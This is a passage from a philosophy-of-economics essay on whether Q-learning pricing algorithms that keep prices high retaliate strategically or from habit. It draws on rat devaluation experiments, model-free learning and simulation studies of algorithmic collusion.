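If a low price after a cut has a purpose because of its history, freezing the table does not remove that purpose. Suppose an experimenter stops feeding Dretske's rat. The next time the light comes on, the rat still presses the lever, and the light still leads to a press because presses brought food in training. Likewise, the entries in a frozen table no longer respond to profit, but they have their values because of earlier profits.

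The same reasoning applies to copies. If a firm loads one trained table into fifty shops, the entries in all fifty come from the same training run, much as an organism inherits a trait that selection favoured in its ancestors. The firm may also select among tables, training many and keeping those whose rivals have stopped cutting prices. Deterrence then helps explain why the remaining tables are in use, even if deterrence never favoured a low price in any single update.

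The theory is harder to apply when the agent faces a new rival. If the rival never reacts to anything, charging a low price after a cut no longer tends to restore high prices, and the first half of Wright's formula fails. Some later versions of the theory define purpose by past effects alone. On those versions, the low price still has its purpose but fails to achieve it, just as a heart that has stopped pumping still has the purpose of pumping blood. The frozen table continues to charge the same price whichever version is correct.

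Critics can accept this history and still deny that the agent has a reason to retaliate. The New York Review of Books describes the behaviours Dennett has in mind as done "for reasons that are not our reasons". A bacterium swims towards sugar for a good reason, but that reason explains its design, and the bacterium doesn't deliberate about it. The same seems true of the pricing agent. We can say what its low price is for, as we can with a heart, without supposing that the agent is trying to achieve anything.

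Dretske hoped to close this gap. He held that once training has recruited an internal state because of what it indicates, the state is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", and its content helps to explain what the animal does. Lockery and Stich accept that this picks out a kind of representation useful for studying animals, but deny that it captures what is essential to human thought. Even on Dretske's account, the pricing agent lacks a representation that would give it a reason to punish. In an always-low table, every row leads to the low price, so the price does not depend on what the row indicates. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the price does depend on this, so the row could come to represent that the rival has just cut its price. But a reason to punish would concern what the rival does next, and the row would represent what the rival did in the previous period.

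## The case that retaliation is habit

Psychologists ask a similar question about animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, or because pressing in that cage has produced food before. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as nothing changes, so experimenters change something after training and watch whether the rat adjusts. If retaliation is a habit, a pricing agent should likewise fail to adjust and keep charging its low price after the reason for it has gone.

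### Goal-directed action and its tests

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call an action goal-directed if it rests on a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. A habit needs neither, because the situation triggers the response when reward has followed that response there before.

One test for habit changes how much the animal wants the outcome. In the classic version, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind for free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused to eat it. When the experimenters returned the lever, it no longer delivered pellets, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing it produced something unpleasant.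 Rats pressed less if they had worked for the pellets they now refused than if they had received those pellets for free. Illness alone cannot explain this, since both groups had been ill. The rats must have learned in training which pellet the lever produced.

A second test keeps the outcome as attractive as before but breaks its link to the action. The experimenter can deliver food just as often when the rat does not press, or arrange that a press cancels food that was about to arrive. A rat that presses because it believes pressing brings food should then stop. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* describes both kinds of test but criticizes researchers for usually defining habit only negatively, as the loss of goal-directed control. An animal might fail these tests for other reasons, such as trouble retrieving what it has learned. There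 is less doubt with a pricing agent, because researchers can read its stored numbers.

Rats can pass the first test early in training and fail it later. In a 1985 review, Dickinson attributed the change less to the amount of practice than to practised rats no longer noticing how pressing more or less changes the amount of food they get. Perez and Dickinson report supporting evidence from different reward schedules. Rats remained sensitive to devaluation when each press had a fixed chance of producing food. They did not remain sensitive when food became available only after some time had passed, so that extra presses gained little, even if a press was just as likely to produce food.

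A pricing agent late in training is in a similar position because it rarely picks prices at random, and so rarely sees what other prices would earn. But the rats had knowledge of the outcome, which could lose its influence on their behavior, while the pricing agent never had such knowledge.

### Habits as stored values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, connected psychologists' distinction between goal-directed and habitual action with model-based and model-free learning. On their account, a rat acting from habit relies on a single stored value for pressing the lever. They describe such values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". If the food becomes repulsive, the stored value doesn't change, so the rat keeps pressing the lever.

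They propose that the brain runs both systems and follows whichever gives the less uncertain estimate. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because a single observation can immediately change the estimated value of every action that leads to the observed situation. But each step of planning adds error, while looking up a stored value adds none. In their simulations, planning controlled lever pressing early in training and stored values controlled it later, as happens in rats.

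Brain damage can leave a rat with only one of the two systems. Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum still respond to devaluation after long training, whereas rats with lesions in the prelimbic cortex ignore it even after moderate training. A pricing agent resembles the second group from its first update. On this account, its retaliation is a habit because of how the agent chooses, no matter how profitable the low price is.

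Other researchers think that repeating an act can make it a habit, whether or not it is rewarded. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) reports evidence for such a mechanism in mice that had to turn left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine release in one part of the striatum tracked how unexpected a movement was after a given sound, but not whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the experimenters triggered this release, the mice became more likely to repeat their earlier choices.

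Q-learning does not raise a price's estimated value just because the agent charges it often, and it lowers that value if poor profits follow. The pricing agent therefore has habits only in Daw and colleagues' sense.

### Devaluing the agent's profit

To run the first test on a pricing agent, an experimenter needs a change that would make a planner stop retaliating, and many changes would not do that. For example, if a tax took all the profit earned at high prices, a planner would have no reason to protect those prices, but it would charge the low price anyway.

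A sharp rise in costs works better. In the market with only two prices, 1.47 and 1.93, the agent faces a frozen rival that follows win-stay, lose-shift. After training, the agent's cost per unit jumps from 1 to 3, so it loses money on every sale and should sell as little as possible. The rival then cuts its price, and its rule keeps it low in the next period. If the agent responds with the low price, it sells about 0.47 units and loses 0.72. If it charges the high price, it sells about 0.13 units and loses only 0.14. The high price is also better for later periods, because the rival's rule then keeps its price low and it takes most of the customers.

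A planner that learned of the new cost would stop retaliating at once, but a frozen table would retaliate exactly as before, because cost is not part of the state and none of the table's entries has changed. Letting the agent first make losses in other states, just as the rats ate their pellets away from the lever, would not help. Each update changes a single entry, so losses in the row for two high prices do not affect the row for a rival's price cut.

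Freezing the table, like disconnecting the lever from the food, is meant to prevent new learning during the test. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, overtrained rats ignore devaluation only when the experimenter withholds the outcome. A pricing agent that is still learning would also adjust once its low prices started to lose money.

How fast the agent adjusts depends on the learning rate and how often it revisits the relevant row. At α = 0.15, one update leaves 85 percent of an entry's old value in place. Four updates leave 0.85⁴, or 52 percent, and twenty leave 4 percent. The new part of the entry includes 0.95 times the highest entry in the next row, which may also still reflect the old cost.

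The agent's choice of price can change long before the old value is gone. Suppose the agent also follows win-stay, lose-shift, and its entries have settled at the profits this rule implies when no prices are picked at random. Staying at high prices forever is worth 0.338/(1 − 0.95) = 6.76. In the row for a rival's price cut, the low price is worth 0.223 + 0.95 × 6.76 = 6.65, since both firms return to high prices afterwards. The high price is worth 0.118 + 0.95 × 6.65 = 6.43.

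After the cost rise, the first retaliation lowers the entry for the low price from 6.65 to 6.50. The second lowers it to 6.38 or less, below the high price's entry of 6.43, so the agent charges the high price the next time it reaches this row. The low price's entry still contains 72 percent of its old value. The high price now loses money too, so its entry falls, and for a while the agent switches between the two prices.

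Even two visits may never happen. Once the rival stops picking prices at random, it has no reason to cut its price, so the agent may never reach the row again. The agent would then keep its old response indefinitely, even with updating switched on.

### Breaking the link to the rival's response

The second test could pair the agent with a rival whose prices do not depend on past prices. Charging a low price then cannot deter the rival from future cuts or bring its prices back up. A planner that knew this would charge whatever earns the most in the current period.

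With only two prices, a planner facing a rival that never punishes cuts would always charge the low one. The trained agent also charges the low price after a cut, so this comparison cannot show whether its retaliation is a habit. After two high prices, however, the agent with its table frozen still charges the high price, even though the rival would not punish a cut. In the standard market, an agent that shows the same restraint by staying at 1.78 could earn about 10 percent more profit every period by cutting its price.

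Testing retaliation itself requires a rival that makes it counterproductive, like the experimenter who cancels food when the rat presses. Suppose the rival sometimes cuts its price at random and always returns to the high price in the next period. If the agent also charges the high price in that next period, the rival stays high until its next random cut. If the agent charges the low price, the rival prices low for the following ten periods. Retaliating gains the agent 0.368 − 0.338 = 0.030 immediately, but it then loses at least 0.115 in each of those ten periods. A planner that knew the rival's rule would not retaliate, but a frozen win-stay, lose-shift table would retaliate every time.

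A table that is still being updated would at first change in the wrong direction. With the entries from the previous example and the original cost of 1, the first retaliation against this rival raises the entry for the low price from 6.645 to 6.650, because the update uses the 0.368 the agent just earned and the next row's value, which was learned against the old rival. The ten bad periods affect the entry only through later updates. Daw and colleagues call this reliance on other stored values bootstrapping, and say it is why model-free learners use experience less efficiently than planners.

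### When habits look like plans

These tests are needed because planners and model-free learners can behave alike in ordinary play. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed how closely a model-free learner's behavior can resemble a planner's in the two-step task, a common laboratory test for planning.

In the simplified version of the task, the subject chooses A or B. Choosing A leads to place *a* on 80 percent of trials and to place *b* on the rest, and choosing B does the reverse. One place gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in *b*, and receives a reward. A simple model-free learner credits A and tends to choose it again, whereas a planner tends to switch to B because B usually leads to *b*. Researchers therefore treat switching after such a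 trial as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues then simulated a model-free agent that used the last trial as its state. It stored a value for each of two actions in each of the four combinations of place and outcome, making eight values, as many as the two-price agent stores. It learned a fixed rule, such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B", and so it switched just when a planner would, without ever predicting where an action would lead. It also earned more reward than the simpler model-free agents. Akam and colleagues call its rule a stimulus-response habit.

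This agent imitated a planner imperfectly because its choices depended only on the last trial, whereas a planner's estimates also reflect earlier trials. A more elaborate agent inferred from many trials which place was currently giving rewards, then used a fixed rule to act on that inference. It behaved very similarly to the planner. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting models to large simulated datasets, but they expected this to be harder with real subjects.

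These results weaken one argument for the strategic view. An agent forced to cut its price keeps it low in the next period, just as the rival retaliates, and Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign of anticipation. The agent with eight values shows that such well-timed behaviour can come from a fixed response to the last period's events. But the results also limit what advocates of the habit view can conclude from behaviour. They know from the pricing agent's program that it doesn't plan, and a planner might charge the same prices in settled play.

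Whether last period's prices give the table enough information to imitate a planner depends on the rival. A frozen rival with a one-period memory sets its next price from those two prices alone, so a planner with a perfect model of that rival would need to know nothing else about the past, and a well-trained table could match the planner in every row. In the best-reply tests, however, only about half of the standard pairs played exact best replies even on the path they settled on.

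A fixed rule stops matching a planner's choices when the rival changes its rule, because last period's prices do not reveal which rule the rival is using. Akam and colleagues suggested a similar change to the two-step task: occasionally reversing which action usually leads to which place. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that did this. After a reversal, a fixed rule such as "after a reward in *b*, choose B" sends the subject to the wrong place, but a planner can learn the new connections and recalculate.

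A pricing agent with a longer memory might cope with some changes of rival. If it had trained against several kinds, the recent sequence of prices could indicate which kind it was facing, and different rows of its table could hold the right response to each. It would then seem to recalculate whenever a familiar rival appeared. But a memory of two periods already takes 15⁴ = 50,625 rows, and the agent's response to an unfamiliar rival would still show that it acts from habit.

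### Goals without planning

Butlin objects to a different step in the argument, the inference that a system has no goals because it doesn't plan. Butlin counts behaviour as instrumental if a system produces it because it contributes to good results over a whole episode, for example by giving access to later rewards. Q-learning programs can meet this condition without looking ahead, so they have goals in a minimal sense, and they keep these goals when their tables are frozen.

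On this account, memory matters more than planning in deciding whether a pricing program is an agent. A program with no memory has only one row in its table of learned values, so the prices it sets cannot move it to a better row. Butlin denies that systems for such problems are generally agents, but a program that remembers last period's prices can be one.

Butlin adds that psychologists mean something different by "goal-directed" when they contrast it with habit, so the pricing program can have a goal in the minimal sense and still fail both tests. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin reserves a more demanding description, "action for reasons", for systems that use a model to search through possible futures. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter condition for agency by requiring an agent to be able to model what its actions would bring about, and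 the pricing program is not an agent by that standard.

Even if one accepts the minimal sense, it does not make retaliation an attempt to influence the rival. On Butlin's account, the agent's goal is more reward over time, which here means profit. A low price serves that goal equally well whether it restores high prices or only limits the loss while the rival prices low.

### Strategic habits in people

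People's habits can be strategic. A shopkeeper may once have worked out that matching every discount discourages a competitor from offering any, and may now match discounts without thinking. Akam and colleagues similarly describe how a planning problem can turn into a habit. Someone who has often travelled from home to work no longer compares every route, but chooses among a few familiar ones depending on whether it is rush hour.

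The shopkeeper's habit gets its purpose from an earlier plan, and the shopkeeper can still revise the habit. If the shop across the road changes hands and the new owner ignores other people's prices, the shopkeeper can notice this and stop matching. The pricing agent has no earlier plan and no second system that could take over.

A closer human parallel is a small child whose tantrums have often brought sweets. A parent could reasonably call the tantrums a ploy if they stopped whenever the child was sick of sweets, even if the child had never thought about why they work. The parent would not call them a ploy if the child kept screaming for sweets and then refused to eat them. The frozen table resembles the second case, since it keeps setting the low price even when every sale at that price loses money.

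A firm's manager can choose the pricing program because it responds to price cuts with low prices, expect rivals to learn this, and replace the program when costs or competitors change. The low prices are then part of a strategy in the full psychological sense, but the strategy is the manager's, not the table's. It would be the same strategy if the manager had typed the low prices into the table by hand.

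## The case that high prices are a by-product of learning

The accounts so far are all attempts to explain the low price that an agent charges after a price cut. Other economists start with the high prices and argue that agents would reach them even without retaliation. Much of their evidence comes from memoryless agents, which cannot respond to a price cut, and from short-sighted agents, which have a discount factor of 0 and so gain nothing from discouraging the next cut. If such agents still price far above the competitive level, how they learn must be the cause.

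### Learning only about the price charged

Because Q-learning revises only the entry for the price just charged, the other entries can be badly out of date. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, measured how much this matters by building agents that revise every entry. After each period, these agents calculate what each of their possible prices would have earned against the rival's actual price, and move each entry towards the corresponding profit. This counterfactual updating requires knowledge of costs and demand, which ordinary Q-learning does not need.

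In the simulated market, two firms sell identical goods that cost 2 to make, and buyers choose the cheaper one if its price is at most 10. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, and the monopoly price is 10. The agents were memoryless and short-sighted, and they explored through optimistic initialisation rather than by choosing prices at random. Agents that updated their value estimates for every price reached 2.13 in all 100 runs, after about 105 periods. Agents that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged settled at a median of 8.34 and never below 5.06.

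When both firms charge 8.34, each serves half the buyers and earns 3.17. By charging 0.10 less, either could win all the buyers and earn 6.24. The agents don't do this because their entries for the lower price fell earlier in training, when the rival was charging even less and they sold nothing. With the learning rate of 0.1 used here, an entry that starts at 15 drops below 3.17 after 15 periods without a sale. Once both agents charge 8.34 in the same period and all their other entries are below 3.17, they keep charging that price permanently. Each further period moves the entry for 8.34 closer to 3.17 and leaves the mistaken entries unchanged.

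Asker and colleagues also proved that if short-sighted agents with counterfactual updating settle on a pair of prices, each price must be the best reply to the other. Agents that update one entry at a time can settle on any price, depending on their starting values. Even agents that knew only that a higher price never sells more could correct some of the entries for prices they had not charged, which lowered the prices they settled on to between 2.03 and 3.84. Adding competitors also lowered prices, and with five firms the median price was competitive even without counterfactual updating.

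### Stopping exploration too early

Random picks should correct the neglected entries, since they make an agent try prices it has stopped choosing. Asker and colleagues added random picks for the first 10,000 periods. The median price was 6.27 when the probability of a random pick fell to 10 percent by the end of those periods, and 4.15 when it was still about 40 percent. In the second case, the median was nearly twice the competitive price even though the agents had tried every price at least 48 times.

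Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about a market where agents use batteries to buy, store and sell electricity. The agents soon behaved as if colluding, and the two argue that this could result from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. In later simulations, reported in *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit such agents. This fits the explanation, because an agent that prices high only by mistake has no protection against a rival that has learned to profit by undercutting it.

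Even plentiful exploration can mislead agents, because both explore at the same time. Lambin (2024) points out in *Less than meets the eye* that each agent first learns what its prices earn against a rival that is also experimenting. In the standard market, this initially favours 1.58, a price above the competitive one. As random price choices become rarer, the rival's behaviour changes and these early values become wrong, but the agent also makes fewer of the random choices that could correct them.

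Lambin believes that simultaneous experiments and slowly changing tables produce both the high prices and the retaliatory low prices after a cut, and that neither causes the other. As evidence, Lambin reports that a memoryless version of Calvano and colleagues' agents also prices above the competitive level. But Calvano and colleagues' own memoryless agents earned far less extra profit than their agents with memory, so Lambin's explanation may account for some of the extra profit but not most of it.

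Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that agents with memory and an interest in future profit can also get stuck in this way. Their firms pick prices partly at random for a fixed number of periods, favouring prices with higher entries, and afterwards always charge the price with the highest entry. If two conditions hold when the random picks end, all firms charge a certain high price forever. The first is that the high price has the highest entry in both the current row and the row "all high". The second is that no other entry in the row "all high" exceeds the value of charging the high price forever.

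In the standard market, that value is 6.76 for the monopoly price. Charging 1.47 forever would be worth 0.368/(1 − 0.95) = 7.36 against a rival that never reacted. An agent whose entry for 1.47 is still 0 easily meets the second condition and never learns that 1.47 would be worth more against such a rival.

Chica and colleagues show that firms can reach this situation when they start from a table filled with zeros. If all of them happen to pick the same high price in every exploratory period, that price's entry grows while the others stay at 0, so the firms "never learn that undercutting pays". The proof shows only that this can happen. For two firms with 15 prices, the guaranteed probability is at most 1 in 50,625, and firms can lock in the competitive price in the same way.

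### Two agents whose estimates move together

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes how two agents can keep returning to high prices even though they never stop choosing some prices at random. One example is a market with two possible prices, 2 and 0.5, and no production costs. Each firm earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low price. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. A firm therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges.

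Suppose two memoryless, short-sighted agents, A and B, have been charging the high price, and a few random low prices have just pushed A's entry for the low price above its entry for the high price. The table shows both agents' entries at the start of each period from then on, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no further random picks. The starting values are invented.

| Period | A's entries (high / low) | A charges | B's entries (high / low) | B charges |
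|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 / 1.020 | low | 1.000 / 0.980 | high |
| 2 | 1.000 / 1.043 | low | 0.900 / 0.980 | low |
| 3 | 1.000 / 1.001 | low | 0.900 / 0.945 | low |
| 4 | 1.000 / 0.964 | high | 0.900 / 0.913 | low |
| 5 | 0.900 / 0.964 | low | 0.900 / 0.946 | low |
| 6 | 0.900 / 0.930 | low | 0.900 / 0.914 | low |
| 7 | 0.900 / 0.899 | high | 0.900 / 0.885 | high |

From period 7 on, both agents charge the high price, and its entry climbs back towards 1. Later, a few random picks of the low price by one agent alone, each earning 1.25, can start the cycle again. The low phase ends because joint low prices pull both agents' entries for the low price down towards 0.625. Their entries for the high price barely change, since the agents hardly ever charge it then, so they still reflect the profits from when both priced high. Banchio and Mantegazza call this linkage between independently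 exploring agents spontaneous coupling.

Neither agent has a rule for answering price cuts. B lowered its price because its own high price had just earned nothing. Someone who saw only the prices would still see a cut, a low price in reply, several periods of low prices and a joint recovery.

Banchio and Mantegazza also prove how much exploration would prevent coupling in a related game. Two players each have 2 dollars, which they can keep or pay into a pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. Keeping the money always earns a player more, but both do better if both pay in than if both keep it. The proof treats learning as a smooth process and assumes that both agents start with the same values. Under these assumptions, the agents are certain to learn to keep the money only if the share of random picks is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g). For g = 1.8,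 that is two thirds of all periods, whereas researchers typically use 10 percent or less. Below the threshold, some starting values still lead the agents to keep the money, and others lead them to pay in at least half the time. Counterfactual updating prevents coupling because it compares both actions against the same rival action.

Coupling also depends on both agents changing their prices at the same time. In period 4 of the example, A returned to the high price alone, earned nothing and went back to the low price. The return succeeded only when both agents made it together. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* studies agents that change their prices at random moments instead. Whenever one agent sets a new price, the other does so at the same moment with probability q. At q = 1 they always move together, and at q = 0 their timing is independent.

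Memoryless agents with 20 prices and a constant rate of exploration earned profits well above the competitive level when q was high and exploration was rare. At q = 0, their profits were close to competitive. In a version with two prices, the experimenters let the agents move together 100,000 times and then made their timing independent. The agents stopped returning to joint high prices and eventually charged the low price most of the time. High prices from coupling are thus more plausible in repeated auctions, where everyone bids at once, than among shops that change their prices whenever stock runs low.

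### When an entry records a correlation

Coupling can mislead the agents because each entry is an average. For a short-sighted agent, it is an average of the profits earned at that price, with recent periods counting more. Those profits depend on the rival's price in the same periods. Suppose that, in the market with prices 2 and 0.5, an agent charged each price 50 times, and the rival charged the same price in 45 of the 50 periods at each price. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all periods count equally.

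| Agent's price | Rival high | Rival low | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 periods at 1 | 5 periods at 0 | 0.90 |
| Low | 5 periods at 1.25 | 45 periods at 0.625 | 0.69 |

The high price has the better average, yet the agent would have earned more from the low price in all 50 periods in which it charged the high one. The high price averaged better only because the rival was usually charging it too. If the rival had charged each price half the time regardless of the agent's price, the high price would have averaged 0.50 and the low price 0.94. In this market, the high price has the better average whenever the rival's price matches the agent's more than about 77 percent of the time.

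An ice-cream seller who raises prices only on hot days will find that high prices go with high profits, but a high price would not bring in customers on a cold day. The agent's entries contain the same kind of correlation. The two firms choose their prices simultaneously, so the agent's price in a given period cannot affect the rival's price in that period.

An agent's price can affect the rival's later prices, as A's cut did when it wiped out the profit from B's high price. But the average combines that effect with everything else that changed the rival's prices, including its random picks and the gradual end of its exploration. An agent that charges the high price because of the 0.90 is therefore not acting on a known effect of its price.

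Memory removes part of this problem. If the rival follows a fixed rule based on last period's prices, all the entries in one row correspond to the same rival price, so they can be compared fairly. With enough further learning, the entries would come to reflect the real consequences of each price. But the rival's rule keeps changing during training, so an agent may have last tried one price against the rival's current rule and another against a rule the rival dropped long ago.

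### What memory and foresight may add

Defenders of the strategic view can accept all these results about memoryless and short-sighted agents. The results show that high prices can arise without strategy, but they don't show that agents with memory and foresight lack it. Calvano and colleagues maintain that randomly exploring agents with both learn genuine collusion. Coupling between memoryless agents also can't explain retaliation, because once the agents' tables are frozen, only those with memory respond to a forced price cut.

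Asker and colleagues first gave their agents memory, then also made them value future profits. Among agents that updated one entry at a time, the median price was 8.34 with neither change, 8.75 with memory alone, and 10, the monopoly price, with memory and a discount factor of 0.95. Asker and colleagues emphasise that most of the increase over the competitive price does not require punishment. Their opponents can point out that the median price rose from 8.75 to 10 when agents also valued future profits.

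Agents with counterfactual updating also priced high, at a median of 6.25, once they had memory and foresight. They could calculate exactly what an undercut would earn in the current period, so they were not overlooking that profit. They did not cut because the row that a cut would lead to had a low value. A rival's punishment could make that value low, but so could outdated experience, because agents that have settled on high prices never visit the row again. Random picks during training brought the median down to 4.59, which suggests that some of the low values were mistakes.

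The experiments with independent timing give the strategic view better support. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* also covers agents with memory. Those that could see the rival's current price kept their profits high even at q = 0, and their prices still fell and recovered after a forced cut. Agents that saw only the rival's average price since their own last change did barely better than agents pricing at random, and they rarely showed this pattern. It is hard for joint moves alone to explain high prices that persist under independent timing but depend on current information about the rival. Still, the experimenters identified retaliation by the similarity of trained agents' price paths, which doesn't establish that retaliation made cuts unprofitable.

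Learning errors and punishment can also occur in the same kind of market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated learning programs that trade on private information in a financial market. The programs sustained high profits by punishing deviations in some conditions and through a bias in learning in others. Chica and colleagues describe some tables that lock in a high price with no punishment and others that contain a grim trigger. They add that after long exploration, a low entry for undercutting may reflect punishment the agent has experienced, because the agent has revised that entry many times.

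Agents in the standard set-up typically try every price in every row of their tables many times, so their tables differ from the untouched ones in the lock-in proof. They have tried undercutting and recorded the results, but while their rival was still changing its behaviour. Once they settle, they stop trying other prices, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that this is why the high prices last.

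## Which effect on the rival a retaliation entry records

An agent that has stopped trying other prices still chooses by comparing the entries in one row of its table. If it retaliates in order to influence its rival, that influence should appear in the comparison that leads it to choose the low price after a cut. Each entry is the sum of present profit and continuation value, but one can calculate the two separately in a market with two prices and a rival whose strategy is known.

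### The low price's lead after a cut

Den Boer and colleagues report that a firm earns 0.3375 per period if both firms price high, 0.3679 if it undercuts alone, 0.1180 if its rival undercuts it, and 0.2229 if both price low. The split of each entry into present and later profit can be calculated from these numbers and δ = 0.95, though they don't give it.

C is the high price and D the low one. The agent's own price comes first, so CD is the row after a rival's cut. If both agents follow win-stay, lose-shift, neither picks prices at random any more, and the entries have settled at the values this implies, then keeping prices high forever is worth 0.3375/(1 − 0.95) = 6.75.

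The example of a sudden rise in costs used rounded versions of the entries in row CD. To four decimals, the low price is worth 0.2229 + 0.95 × 6.75 = 6.6354. The high price is worth 0.1180 + 0.95 × 6.6354 = 6.4216, since after choosing it the agent can at best retaliate one period late.

The low price's entry is higher by 0.2138. Present profit accounts for 0.1049 of this difference (0.2229 − 0.1180). The remaining 0.1089 (0.95 × (0.3375 − 0.2229)) arises because the rival prices high in the next period if the agent has retaliated and low if it hasn't. So about half of the difference records an effect on the rival, which is its return to high prices.

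The same calculation gives different results for the other rules. In the table below, a plus sign means the low price does better than the high one.

| Rule of both agents | Last prices | Entry for low price | Entry for high price | Low price's lead this period | Low price's lead later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CD | 6.6354 | 6.4216 | +0.1049 | +0.1089 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | 6.6715 | 6.7500 | +0.0304 | −0.1089 |
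| Grim trigger | CD | 4.4580 | 4.3531 | +0.1049 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | CC | 4.6030 | 6.7500 | +0.0304 | −2.1774 |
| Always low | CD | 4.4580 | 4.3531 | +0.1049 | 0 |

Under grim trigger, a rival that has cut its price keeps it low for good, whatever the agent does. Because the agent's low price cannot bring the rival's price back up, the whole lead of 0.1049 is present profit. The agent charges the low price for the same reason any seller would when a competitor's price is low and will stay low.

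Even under win-stay, lose-shift, the agent would still retaliate without the 0.1089. Its restraint, however, depends on that amount. After two high prices, cutting would earn the agent 0.0304 more this period, and it holds its price only because a cut would cost it 0.1089 later, when the rival responds. Deleting the later part of every entry would therefore end the agent's restraint but not its retaliation. Restraint also requires some patience, because 0.1146δ exceeds 0.0304 only when δ is above 0.265. After a cut, the agent would choose the low price at any δ, including 0. Restraint therefore has a better claim than retaliation to being chosen for the sake of what the rival does next.

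The win-stay, lose-shift table is also odd in that row DC, which the agent reaches after cutting its own price, contains the same two numbers as row CD. The punisher and the cheater have equal reason to charge the low price, because each expects the other to charge it and both need a joint low period to get back to high prices. Calvano and colleagues remark that it is tempting to describe their cheating agent as "actively participating in its own punishment". This description is literally true in the two-price market, where the cheater's own entries favor the low price, and the cheater needs no sense of which agent wronged the other to act on them.

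These figures assume that random picks have stopped, but a trained agent learned its entries while the rival was still exploring. This matters most for grim trigger. If the rival picks at random in a tenth of all periods, an agent that charges the high price after a cut has a 5 percent chance of meeting a random high price, which would restart high prices for both firms. Charging the low price gives up this chance. The low price still has the higher entry, but it now gains 0.1012 in the present and loses 0.0470 later, so the agent retaliates despite the effect on later prices. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the same amount of randomness only reduces the later gain from 0.1089 to 0.0824.

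### Why deterrence gets no credit

Grim trigger is the harshest deterrent available in this market. A firm that cuts its price against it gains 0.0304 and then loses 2.1774. Yet the row used to carry out the threat has the same entries, 4.4580 and 4.3531, as the corresponding row in an always-low table, which deters nothing because it has no high prices to protect.

The entry for retaliation doesn't record deterrence, because an entry counts only what follows a price charged in its own row, and in row CD the rival has already cut its price. Deterrence consists of cuts that the rival doesn't make. The profit from deterrence arrives while both firms are pricing high, so the updates add it to the entries in row CC. If deterrence works perfectly, the agent never visits row CD and nothing updates the entry for retaliation.

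The entries in the agent's table depend on what the rival does, not on why it does it. Suppose a court order, rather than the prospect of low prices, stopped the rival from cutting after two high prices. If the rival behaved as before in the other rows, every number in the table would be the same. Even if high prices last only because the rival doesn't dare to cut, their contribution to the continuation value raises the entries for both responses to a cut.

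The loss that deters the rival from cutting its price appears in the rival's own table. The entry for cutting after two high prices is 6.6715, just below the 6.75 for staying high. Against an agent that always priced high, cutting in every period would be worth 7.36.

Someone choosing between whole rules would credit retaliation with this difference. An agent that followed win-stay, lose-shift but charged the high price after a cut by either firm would always charge the high price. A rival that learned this would undercut it in every period, leaving the agent with 0.1180 per period, or 2.36 in total, instead of 6.75, so retaliation is worth 4.39 on this comparison. Its advantage in the table is 0.2138 because the table compares two prices in a single period and holds the rival's rule fixed. The agent makes only this second comparison, though a manager deciding which software to install can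 make the first.

### Credible threats

The absence of deterrence from retaliation's entry doesn't by itself show that retaliation isn't strategic, because game theorists deliberately leave deterrence out too. A clever rival can ignore a threat that the firm would rather not carry out, so they call a threat credible only if the punishment is worth carrying out after the rival has cut its price. By then deterrence has failed, and its value can no longer be a reason to punish. A human manager who reasoned perfectly, and took the rival's rule as given, would compare the same two sums as the table.

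The simplest credible punishment is Friedman's, which Fudenberg and Maskin describe. It is a grim trigger with the competitive price as its low price. As long as the others charge that price, charging it is also the most profitable choice, so present profit alone is enough to support the retaliation entry.

Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s that firms can threaten a punishment worse than competition. *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint* (Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel, 2009) explains the scheme, known as stick and carrot. After a deviation, all firms price so low for one or more periods (the stick) that they may earn less than under competition, or even lose money. They then return to the collusive price (the carrot). During the stick phase, each firm would earn more by charging a higher price. Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*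 (1988) explains that a player tempted to escape its punishment can be deterred "simply by restarting the punishment already in effect".

In the simulated market, if both firms charge a punishment price of 1.20, each earns 0.0980. A firm that refused to take part would charge about 1.37 and earn 0.1211, so punishing lowers its current profit by 0.0231. In return, it gets back to high prices one period sooner, which is worth 0.95 × (0.3375 − 0.0980) = 0.2275. If a table had learned this scheme, charging the low price after a price cut would lose money now and recover it later through the rival's response, just as restraint does, so current profit could not explain the retaliation.

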